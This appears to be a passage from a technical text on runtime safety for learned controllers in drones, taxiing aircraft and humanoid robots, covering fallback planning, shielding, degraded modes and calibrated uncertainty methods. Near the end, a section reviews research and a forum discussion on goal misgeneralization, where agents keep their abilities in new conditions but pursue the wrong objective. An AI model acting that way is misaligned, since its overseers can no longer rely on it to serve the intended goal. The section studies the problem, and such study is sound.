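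Finally, the backup and the decision module need accurate information about the state. If a sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 2 metres, the car brakes 2 metres too late and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second, even though the proof is correct. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, and note that reconstructing it from partial measurements is prone to error. The F-16 system blocks the automatic pull-up whenever a supporting subsystem fails, because with a wrong estimate of which way is up, it could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Unlike the taxiing aircraft's braking controller, a backup that steers by the same camera as the learned controller would lose its guarantee just when the alarm went off.

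## Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A backup controller that is safe in general can still cause an accident if it takes over in the wrong place. A drone that loses its vision can usually land, but not on a busy road. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot arm carrying a mug can set it down only if it can reach a suitable surface.

An unfamiliar input can also remove the information the backup needs. If the drone finds its position by camera, it can no longer locate the road once the images become unreliable.

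Some designs assume that a safe fallback is always available. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists responses, starting with a braking manoeuvre that engineers must have verified for every state in which the robot operates. Such a manoeuvre may be realistic for a slow robot on a flat floor, but a drone has none, so its controller has to keep a safe landing place within reach while the camera still works.

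### Recovery sets with partial information

In the Simplex rule, the backup controller could use the full state $x_t$. In 2023, Sinha and colleagues defined a recovery set for a system that has lost part of this information. Let $y_t = g(x_t)$ be the measurements that stay accurate when the learned model fails. For the taxiing aircraft this is the speed, and for the drone it is the tilt, the velocity and the rate of rotation. A recovery policy $\pi_R$ chooses actions from these measurements alone. A set $\mathcal{X}_R$ of safe states is a recovery set if

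$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal{X}_R \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_R \text{ and every } w \in \mathcal{W},$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ contains all the disturbances that the designers allow for. A system in this set stays in it, however wrong its camera-based estimate becomes, and doesn't need to know where in the set it is.

For the aircraft, the recovery set is all stopped positions on the runway, and the policy is to send a zero command. A drone parked away from the road is in a similar set. A recovery set can also contain moving states. If the airspace above a landing site is clear, all states more than 2 metres up can form a recovery set, with a policy that keeps the drone level and climbing.

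Most states in normal flight may be outside any recovery set. For example, a drone that has to stay inside a walled area cannot avoid the walls without knowing its position. If it can't use its camera, it has to reach a recovery set without it, which is possible only from some places.

### Planning two courses at once

Fallback-Safe MPC, the algorithm of Sinha and colleagues, uses model predictive control, like SODA-MPC. It computes two plans at each step and carries out only their first action, which they share. The normal plan $u_0, \dots, u_T$ pursues the task using the learned model's estimate. The fallback plan $u^F_0, \dots, u^F_T$ uses only the trustworthy measurements and leads to a recovery set. With $\mathcal{X}$ for the permitted states and $C$ for the cost of the normal plan, the planner solves

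$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & C(u_0, \dots, u_T) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \mathcal{R}_k \subseteq \mathcal{X} \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, T, \\
& \mathcal{R}_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal{X}_R, \\
& u_0 = u^F_0,
\end{aligned}$$

and also keeps all actions within the limits of the motors. $\mathcal{R}_k$ contains every state the system could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given any allowed disturbance and any tolerated error in the current estimate.

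These constraints limit the taxiing aircraft's position and speed under its normal plan. As in the earlier example, its fallback here is to straighten the wheels and brake, and this calculation ignores the shared first action. Even if the network estimates that the aircraft is pointing straight down the runway, a heading error within the tolerated range could make it drift 1.5 metres sideways while it brakes from 5 metres per second. Its estimated distance from the centre line may also be off by 1.3 metres. To be sure of stopping within the 6-metre limit from that speed, the aircraft must keep its estimated distance below about 3.2 metres. At 10 metres per second it could drift 6.1 metres, so it would have no safe fallback even from the centre line. The planner would have to keep its speed below about 8.8 metres per second, even in perfect weather.

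Designers choose how much error to tolerate. Tolerating more error makes normal operation more cautious, while tolerating less makes the system fall back more often.

The two plans share their first action because the alarm may come at the next step. If the normal plan sped up while the fallback plan braked, and the alarm came after the first step, the fallback plan would no longer fit because it starts from a state the drone has already left. Making a new plan would require a position estimate, which would have just become unreliable. When the first action is the same, the drone has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the second. The planner checked the whole plan one step earlier, when the estimate was still good.

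If no alarm comes, the planner can turn the rest of the drone's fallback plan into a valid fallback plan for the next step by adding one action from the recovery policy to the end. A planner that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has at least one.

Engineers had already used the shared first action for cars. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a controller that computes a normal course and an emergency course from the same state, so the car never has to choose between them. The emergency course can use a different model of the car's motion, such as one with the longer braking distance of a wet road. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) explains that the planner gives up some normal performance when the two courses conflict. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information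 and Limited Sensing* (2026) applies the technique to groups of robots, each of which keeps a fallback plan that ends in a safe resting state. Sinha and colleagues combined the planner with a calibrated monitor and a fallback that works without the full state, whereas many earlier designs assumed perfect detection of faults.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper guarantees that the state and the actions stay within their limits at every step, both before and after the alarm. It assumes that:

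- the planner finds a valid pair of plans at the first step, when there is no alarm;
- every estimate before the alarm is within the tolerance;
- the remaining measurements are always accurate, and disturbances stay within $\mathcal{W}$;
- the designers have a recovery set and policy that also work for the estimated state, which may differ from the true one by a tolerated error.

The second assumption depends on the monitor, and the calibration described earlier limits the probability that it fails. The third assumption has no such safeguard. If the aircraft's wheels slipped on a wet runway and its encoders misread the speed, the theorem would no longer apply.

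The fourth assumption fails in one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations. A drone that has landed right at the edge of the road is safe, but a position estimate that is off by 5 centimetres may place it on the road, and the planner then finds no valid plan. The researchers therefore also trigger the fallback whenever the planner finds no solution.

The guarantee also requires the planner to solve its optimization problem exactly. Standard software can do this for linear models, like the one used for the simulated drone. For nonlinear models, the researchers propose checking the fallback plan against a random sample of disturbances and errors, which only approximates the guarantee.

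### Two drone simulations

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that moved in a vertical plane. It chose an action every 0.15 seconds and planned about 1.7 seconds ahead. Wind could push it sideways at about 0.33 metres per second. Its camera gave its position to within 5 centimetres until vision failed, and then the estimates became random. The simulations assumed a perfect monitor, so they tested the planning but not the detection.

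In the first simulation, the drone lost its vision while landing. Its recovery set was the airspace above 2 metres. The comparison controller allowed for small errors but assumed they would never exceed the tolerance. With that controller, the drone crashed when vision failed 1.5 seconds into the flight, whereas with Fallback-Safe MPC it aborted the landing and climbed away.

In the second example, the drone flies to a target on the far side of a 2-metre-wide road. If it loses vision, it has to land on one side or the other. The two sides are separate recovery sets, so the planner solves its problem once for each and uses whichever valid solution scores better on its objective. The drone first keeps a landing on the near side within reach and slows down as it approaches the road. It crosses once it has found a plan for landing on the far side without its camera. The comparison controller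 flies normally and looks for a fallback only after the failure, using its last good estimate. By then it can no longer avoid the road and crash-lands on it.

The drone therefore needed to have flown differently beforehand, because knowing its last position was not enough. It has to fly more slowly and take a less direct course on every flight, even if its vision never fails. These flights are illustrative, with no statistics on how much time the detour adds or how often the method succeeds.

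The algorithm also never returns to normal operation after an alarm. The drone completes the fallback plan and then follows the recovery policy until the end of the run, so a false alarm ends the mission. One obstacle is that the monitor's calibration covers only the first fault in a run. Sinha and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Checking a backup plan while the system runs

A recovery set can be as simple as "parked away from the road", but a classic Simplex backup needs a proof of safety for every state from which it might take over. Proof time can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and each obstacle whose position can vary adds more variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposes checking only the state the system is about to enter.

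*Model predictive shielding* simulates one step of the learned controller's action, followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup. If the backup stays within the permitted states and reaches a set of states that the designers have already proved safe, the system carries out the learned action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The safety proof works as it does for Simplex. If the check takes too long, the system can safely treat it as failed.

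The backup consists of a recovery policy, which brings the robot close to a resting state such as standing upright, and a second policy, which keeps it there. Only the second policy must be proven to work in advance. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the system simulates what it will do before relying on it. Control returns to the learned controller as soon as its next action passes the check.

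Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that must move right while keeping a pole within about 9 degrees of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned controller was always safe and travelled further than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the learned controller visited were safe, while the shielded controller was safe throughout. Without the recovery policy, the shielded controller was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the small set of states proved safe in advance.

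Looking only one step ahead can make a shield too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods in a simulated hallway, where a robot must pass a moving obstacle and can hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot returned to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal, and the normal controller was in charge for 55.3% of the steps. With a control barrier function based on the same backup, the robot also failed to reach the goal, and the normal controller was in charge for 28.8% of the steps. The third method, gatekeeper, searches up to 10 seconds ahead for a later moment when the backup could still take over. With it, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and reached the goal, and the normal controller was in charge for 87.5% of the steps.

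Bastani's proof assumes that the designers know exactly how the system moves. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, instead uses a model learned from data that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each step $t$, the learned controller may act only if the backup can recover with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon_t$, and the total risk over a run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may add only 0.001% on average. The method still needs a backup with a known safe set, and measurements that are accurate apart from a little noise.

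### Black-Box Simplex

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and allows the backup controller to be wrong. At each step, the unverified controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with it. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the system would stay safe throughout the sequence and with its last command repeated forever. If the module accepts the sequence, it stores it and carries out the first command. If it rejects the sequence, or the check takes too long, it carries out the next command from the last sequence it accepted.

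This approach again uses a shared first action, but the two controllers can be of any design. The system is safe whatever commands they propose, as long as the decision module's check is correct and the system starts with a safe sequence. A poor backup only makes the module reject more commands.

In one test, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed commands 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7.

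In another test of Black-Box Simplex, the backup for a group of simulated F-16s used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft and the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and pushed them much further off course. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft just over 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern resembling a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

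The simulation may be too slow for large groups of aircraft. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, checking one minute of flight for 15 aircraft takes about 16 seconds on a single processor, while the controller makes a decision every 2 seconds. The stored sequence keeps the aircraft safe when a check is late, but the normal controller can't make progress if every check is late.

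| | Fallback-Safe MPC | Model predictive shielding | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers prove in advance | a recovery set and its policy | a safe set near rest and the policy that holds it | that the safety check is correct |
| Information needed to follow the backup | trustworthy measurements only | the full state | none, since the commands are stored |
| Return to the learned controller | never | when its next action passes the check | when a new sequence passes the check |

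Neither shielding nor Black-Box Simplex includes an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, so both, like classic Simplex, may allow a dangerous action if rain makes the position estimate wrong. Black-Box Simplex could be combined with such an alarm, because the system can follow a stored command sequence without a camera. But it can't correct its course while doing so. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about the robots' speeds, the range of possible positions widened with every step, which makes a long stored sequence harder to prove safe.

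### Learning which states a humanoid can recover from

A walking humanoid robot has no simple recovery set. Whether it can regain its balance may depend on whether a foot slips or grips, and simulating the outcome at every step would take too long. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to predict whether a given balancing policy can bring the robot back to a steady stance within 3 seconds. The robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, and 69 numbers describe its state.

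The network learns from simulated attempts to recover. Ordinary walking produces few states near the limit of what the robot can recover from, so the researchers trained a second policy to find them. This policy adjusts the hip joints and pushes the torso to bring the robot into unfamiliar states, but avoids those that the network already confidently classifies as unrecoverable. The balancing policy then tries to recover from these states, and the network trains on the results. The process took 30 rounds and about six hours.

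Some states remain unfamiliar even then, so random network distillation provides a second estimate, of how uncertain the prediction is. The monitor treats any highly uncertain state as unrecoverable, and switches to the balancing policy if either the predicted outcome is too poor or the uncertainty is too high.

On a difficult test set, where the robot had been pushed for a full second, the network recognized 89% of the recoverable states, up from 67% before the exploration. Of the states it classified as recoverable, 94% were recoverable. Feng and colleagues then tested the monitor on a simulated walking robot, with 4,096 runs for each setting. The "degraded" walker had very noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

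| Longest push | Healthy walker: falls without → with monitor | Healthy: runs with a switch | Degraded walker: falls without → with monitor | Degraded: runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% | 35.0% → 10.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% → 0.4% | 2.8% | 37.7% → 11.7% | 93.8% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% → 8.9% | 20.2% | 47.8% → 20.8% | 94.8% |

The degraded walker benefited most, with 57% to 70% fewer falls. But when the walker wasn't pushed, the monitor interrupted 93% of its runs, although only 35% would have ended in a fall. So many interruptions may be acceptable while engineers are developing a controller and a fall could break an expensive robot, but hardly in daily use.

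For the healthy walker, the monitor predicted every fall but prevented only 13% to 31% of them, depending on the length of the pushes. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining falls mainly to the large random variations in their simulation, and expect fewer on a real robot. They tried the monitor on a real G1 but report no fall rates for that robot. Under the longest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground on average 0.58 seconds after the monitor first predicted a fall with high confidence, which may leave time to soften the fall.

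The predictions are also uncalibrated, so they come with no guaranteed limit on missed detections. The monitor reacts only when the robot is close to losing its balance. It does not make the robot walk more carefully beforehand to keep recovery possible, whereas the drone's planner does take this kind of precaution by slowing the drone before it reaches the road.

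## Degrading: changing the objective to preserve safety

In the road-crossing simulation, the drone flew slowly and took a detour on every flight, whether or not its camera failed. A controller that degrades reserves most of this caution for unfamiliar conditions, where it keeps operating but pursues a different objective.

### Three ways to change the problem

Let $u$ be a plan, $J(u)$ its task cost, such as travel time, and $h(u)$ its safety margin, which is negative if the plan breaks a limit. The normal problem is

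$$\text{minimize } J(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(u) \ge 0.$$

Suppose a car's camera always shows 50 metres of clear road ahead. The car's task is to drive as fast as it safely can, and its margin is the clear road that would be left if it braked to a stop. With the brakes from the earlier example, it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, 30 metres from 15, and 15 metres from 10, so it normally drives at 20 metres per second.

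The first option is to *tighten the limits* as uncertainty grows. The constraint becomes $h(u) \ge m$, where $m$ is the possible error in the estimated clear distance. If rain makes the estimate uncertain by 20 metres, the car slows to 15 metres per second.

A tightened limit can leave the planner with no valid plan. Suppose $m$ jumps from 0 to 20 metres while the car is moving at 20 metres per second. Even if the car brakes at once, it needs 50 metres to stop, and the new limit allows only 30. The planner then needs a rule for choosing among plans that all break the limit.

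Giving safety *strict priority* supplies that rule. The planner first finds the smallest shortfall that any plan can achieve,

$$s^* = \min_u \max(0,\; m - h(u)),$$

and then minimizes $J(u)$ among the plans with that shortfall. The car brakes until it reaches 15 metres per second and then holds that speed. (Many controllers instead add a weighted penalty for the shortfall to the task cost, but then a large enough gain in travel time can outweigh a safety violation.)

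The third option is to *drop the task* and maximize $h(u)$. In this example, the car stops.

| Possible error $m$ | Tightened limit | Strict priority | Task dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | stop |
| 20 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | stop |
| 35 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | stop |
| 60 m | no valid plan | stop | stop |

Strict priority gives the same result as a tightened limit when some plan has enough margin, and the same result as dropping the task when no plan does. Both depend on a realistic value of $m$. If the learned model is overconfident in the rain and reports an error of 2 metres, the car barely slows down.

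### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, built a degraded mode for a taxiing aircraft on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. As in the earlier taxiing example, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the position of the centre line, which the aircraft uses to steer. The designers wanted to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

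Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without the network, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence.

| Monitor | How it works | When the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the measured velocity over time | by preference |
| Computer vision | finds the centre line by detecting edges and patterns | if GPS is unavailable or its error is larger |
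| Inertial | adds up the measured acceleration, starting from the best earlier estimate | if neither of the others is available |

The vision monitor also resets the GPS monitor's position, since small velocity errors add up.

A contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to issue one of three commands. It issues NORMAL near the centre line, where the network is responsible for performance, SLOW further out, and HALT beyond that. The manager also predicts where the aircraft would stop and can issue SLOW or HALT if that point is too far from the centre line. The engineers generated both the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software meets them.

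The prediction matters because the current position can look safe. Suppose an aircraft is 3 metres from the centre line, pointing 3 degrees away from it and moving at 10 metres per second. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 50 metres and stops 5.6 metres from the centre line, just inside the 6-metre limit from the earlier example. At 5 metres per second, it would stop after 12.5 metres, only 3.7 metres from the centre line. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, so SLOW keeps a safe stop available for longer.

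SLOW also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. At half the speed, the camera takes twice as many images of each stretch of runway. This helps if the problem is a shadow or a patch of faded paint, but less if evening light spoils every image in the same way. The inertial monitor, however, becomes less accurate with time. If its measured acceleration is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, its position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 2 metres after 20. Slowing down helps the inertial monitor only if GPS or vision returns in the meantime.

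A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. The system uses it to recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT, whereas most designs use such a monitor to raise the alarm. This is a sensible use of an imperfect anomaly score, because if an unfamiliar image passes the check and the aircraft returns to normal speed too early, the position monitors can still slow it again.

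The team deliberately tested the system with poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi the aircraft at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both tests. In the second, they issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the aircraft's predicted position. Cofer concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component.

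The presentation gives no failure rates, number of runs or count of unnecessary stops, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how reliably. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a runway, where GPS and a painted line reveal the aircraft's position. But if those sources are good enough to supervise the network, they may be good enough to steer by. Heavy rain could also make the vision monitor fail along with the network.

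The Collins design follows the first edition of the ASTM standard F3269. The later edition (ASTM, 2021) includes a machine-learning autopilot among its examples.

### Steering back towards familiar states

A controller can also make familiarity part of its objective, choosing actions that keep the system in states like those in its training data. The simplest way is to use a density model and allow only actions for which $P(x,u) \ge c$, where $P(x,u)$ is the density of training data around state $x$ and action $u$, and $c$ is a threshold.

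This rule fails because it ignores what happens later. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares it to flying a drone by avoiding only the obstacles in its next step. The drone flies straight towards a tree until it is too close to turn. Similarly, a system can pass through familiar states that lead inevitably to unfamiliar ones.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density with a function that looks ahead:

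$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\dots} \; \max_{t \ge 0} \; \big(-\log P(x_t,u_t)\big).$$

The quantity $-\log P$ is high when the data are sparse. $G$ is therefore the greatest unfamiliarity that the system will meet after taking action $u_0$, if it chooses all its later actions as well as possible. To compute it, Kang and colleagues start with $G = -\log P$ and repeat the update

$$G(x,u) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log P(x,u),\; \min_{u'} G\big(f(x,u),u'\big)\Big\}.$$

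Suppose the threshold is $c = 0.1$, so $G$ may be at most $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$. Action A has a density of 0.4, but the best density available after it is 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2 and leads to states where the system can stay at 0.2 indefinitely. The simple rule allows both actions. But after one update, $G$ rises from 0.9 to 4.6 for A and stays at 1.6 for B, so the controller must choose B.

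If $G$ is exact, a system that starts within the limit always has another action within it. A recovery set has the same property, but for physical safety instead of familiarity. Planning further ahead with the simple rule doesn't guarantee this, because for any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case with a dead end just beyond it.

In practice, a neural network learns $G$ from recorded data, without a model of the physics. The network's errors weaken the guarantee, and a discount factor used to stabilize training weakens it further for later steps. The researchers used the learned function to limit a planner in three simulations: a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood sugar control for a patient. With the best threshold for each method, the planner earned higher rewards in all three simulations under this limit than under the simple density rule, a limit based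 on ensemble disagreement, or no limit.

The threshold largely determines the behavior. With a loose threshold, the hopping robot acted on bad predictions and fell over. With a moderate one, it hopped to its target. With the strictest, it stood still, which was familiar and safe but did not accomplish the task.

A familiar state is not necessarily safe, though. Kang and colleagues could use falls as a sign of unfamiliarity because their data contained mostly states in which the robot had not failed. If the data had included many falls, a fallen robot would have been in a familiar state. The method also works best when the controller's own actions cause the unfamiliarity, as when a drone flies into a strange cave and can turn back. It is less useful when the unfamiliarity comes from something the drone's steering can't change, such as rain.

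*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses the first problem by treating known failures and unfamiliar situations as separate dangers. The method trains a *world model* to predict how a robot's actions will change what its cameras see. In unfamiliar situations, such a model can wrongly predict a safe outcome. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

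Seo and colleagues therefore define the safety of a predicted state $z$ as

$$\ell(z) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - \text{uncertainty})\},$$

where $\ell_{\text{known}}$ is negative for known failures, $\epsilon$ is a threshold set by conformal prediction on familiar runs, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. A state with too much uncertainty counts as a failure. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the long-term safety value is

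$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_u V(z')\Big\},$$

with $z'$ as the next predicted state. While the task policy's next action keeps $V$ above a small positive limit, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it drops the task and takes the action with the highest $V$. Seo and colleagues call this a fallback policy, but it has no proof of safety and relies on the same world model, so it is closer to a degraded mode.

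They tested it in 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| What the filter avoids | Safe success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty due to missing data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total disagreement between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

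Adding uncertainty to the safety objective cut failures by a third compared with using known failures alone, but left more attempts unfinished. The last row uses a cruder measure of uncertainty that also reacts to randomness that more data would not remove. It prevented slightly more failures but made the robot so cautious that it succeeded less often than with no filter. The better version still failed in a fifth of the attempts. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear later.

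### Relying less on the learned model

Instead of changing the objective, a system can give the learned model less influence as inputs become less familiar. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, blend the model's prediction with a simple default:

$$p(y \mid x) = T(x)\,p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-T(x)\big)\,p_{\text{default}}(y \mid x).$$

In this formula, $x$ is the input and $y$ the quantity to predict. The weight $T(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the input is from the training data. A small network computes this weight. The network's structure prevents the weight from rising as the distance grows and brings it to zero at extreme distances. Designers can choose a default based on what they know about the system. If they don't, for numerical predictions TrustMix uses a bell curve with the same average and spread as the model's predictions on the training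 data.

Suppose that the taxiing network places the aircraft 4 metres left of the centre line, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The default is the centre line itself, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If $T = 0.25$, the blended estimate is 1 metre to the left, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.3^2 + 0.75 \times 1^2 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \times 4^2} \approx 1.9 \text{ metres}.$$

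The last term under the root reflects the disagreement between the model and the default, and here it contributes most of the uncertainty.

Ziomek and colleagues fitted the weights on familiar data only, which works because some familiar inputs are more unusual than others. They then measured the *negative log-likelihood* under changed conditions, a score that is lower when a prediction gave a higher probability to what happened. The middle column shows a simpler method that widens the model's uncertainty with distance but doesn't change its central prediction.

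| Changed conditions | Original model | Wider uncertainty | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather at new stations and times | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Ship's engine power in unusual operation | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| Distorted photographs of faces | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Review scores on Google Play | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The gains vary because distance is not always a good guide to error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the faces but only 0.08 for the ship. The default also matters. In a synthetic test where typical values became smaller farther from the training data, TrustMix scored 0.71 with its standard default and 0.66 with the correct one. The original model scored 11.29, so even the imperfect default was a large improvement. A badly wrong default could do more harm, and designers cannot use TrustMix to determine which default is right.

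In Dymond's terms, this is a *passive* form of graceful degradation, because the system handles unfamiliar data without retraining or new information, but the objective does not change. An aircraft that uses only the blended average will still follow the centre line at full speed, and if it is 4 metres to the left, it will now correct too little. The blend improves safety only if the planner also uses the larger uncertainty, for example to tighten its limits. Averaging can itself be dangerous. If one prediction has a pedestrian going left and the other right, the average puts them in the middle, where neither prediction places them.

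Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy instead of the prediction. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average risk is acceptable, and a new policy $\pi$ that may perform better. The system then uses

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(u \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(u \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(u \mid x)\big),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

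In this example, accelerating breaks a safety limit half the time, while braking and coasting never do.

| Policy | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 24% | 71% | 5% | 2.4% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 20% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| New | 10% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

Designers don't know these risks in advance, but they have records of what happened under the safe policy. If the limited policy would accelerate five times as often, each recorded acceleration counts five times in the estimate of that policy's risk. The method starts with a low $\beta$ and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next unknown outcome, would exceed the permitted level $\alpha$. In this example, with $\alpha = 5\%$, it would stop at a $\beta$ of about 4.4, or somewhat lower because of the allowance.

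If the largest possible loss is $B$, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change if one record were replaced by another. The proof assumes exact weights, which the practical version only approximates.

In tests on three datasets, including one of robot arm movements, the method kept violations at the target of 20% while a model chose new examples to learn from. In another test, a language model searched for better sequences in a simulated version of molecular design, and without a limit on violations, over 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, since the model wasted fewer attempts. Such limits are far too loose for a vehicle, and none of the tests involved driving or flying.

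The guarantee covers the change the system makes to its own policy, but it assumes that the situations the system meets stay the same. Designers may therefore have to recalibrate when conditions change, such as when it starts to rain. The guarantee also limits risk only on average. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the car still accelerates 5% of the time, even with an obstacle directly ahead if the safe policy sometimes accelerates there too. A hard limit on stopping distance would rule this out.

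### An agent that abandons its goal

All of these methods assume that designers can replace or restrain what a learned system pursues. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens if the goal changes by itself. A utility function measures what an agent tries to achieve. The post conjectures, based on an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that if a well-trained agent is so far out of distribution that it no longer pursues the intended goal, it won't act intelligently either. If so, a soldier robot in a strange environment might stop functioning, but it would not defect to the enemy with its fighting skills intact.

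One commenter firmly rejects this, arguing that the parts of a network that make it capable have to work during training and may keep working elsewhere, but nothing ensures that they still serve the same goal. Experiments by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* support the objection: agents kept their abilities in new conditions but pursued the wrong objective. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this *goal misgeneralization* and point out that it can happen even if the designers specified the goal correctly.

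Another commenter proposes deliberately abandoning the goal when an input is unfamiliar. An autoencoder would check whether each input fits the training data, and if one didn't, a lower-level controller would bring the machine to a controlled stop. For example, a factory robot chasing a dropped part might open an emergency exit, then stop because the daylight and open sky look nothing like a factory.

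A reply objects that this works only if the system can first detect that it is off-distribution. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with its own AI. The robot has never worked with another AI, but the machine may look enough like the rest of the factory for the autoencoder to compress it well. The autoencoder might even compress it to the wrong point, so that the robot treats the machine as something else. The reply suggests that "off-distribution" may not be quite the right concept, because the important question is whether training taught the correct behavior for the situation, and an input can look familiar even when training did not.

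The commenter who proposed the controlled stop also suggests having the robot predict its upcoming observations and shut down if its prediction errors add up to more than usual. This could catch a machine that looks ordinary but behaves strangely. However, the robot can respond only after the errors have occurred, and a robot that predicts the world perfectly can still pursue the wrong goal.

The objection is strongest against a design that relies on the learned agent to adopt a safer goal. If the agent's goal can change unnoticed, the way it interprets an instruction to be careful can too. In the Collins system, separate software issues the speed command, so the command doesn't depend on the network interpreting an instruction or adopting a new goal.

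### How a degraded mode can fail

A system may spend little time in its degraded mode, so engineers have little experience of how it behaves there. If an aircraft enters SLOW on one trip in 1,000, it takes 300,000 trips to collect 300 examples. Even if all 300 go well, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. Slow driving may also be unfamiliar to a network trained at normal speed, in which case slowing down in response to one unfamiliar input creates another. Engineers can reduce both problems by deliberately using the degraded mode in good conditions, when the normal controller can take over, though practice on clear days does not show how the mode works in the rain that triggers it.

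Slowing down can also be dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and another driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car did. If the car slows to 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 15 metres and the driver just avoids it. If the car stops, the driver would need a gap of 30 metres to avoid hitting it, so they collide. In the table of speeds, dropping the task looked like the safest choice because the margin included only the road ahead. Slowing more gently would give the driver more room, but the car would need more clear road in front.

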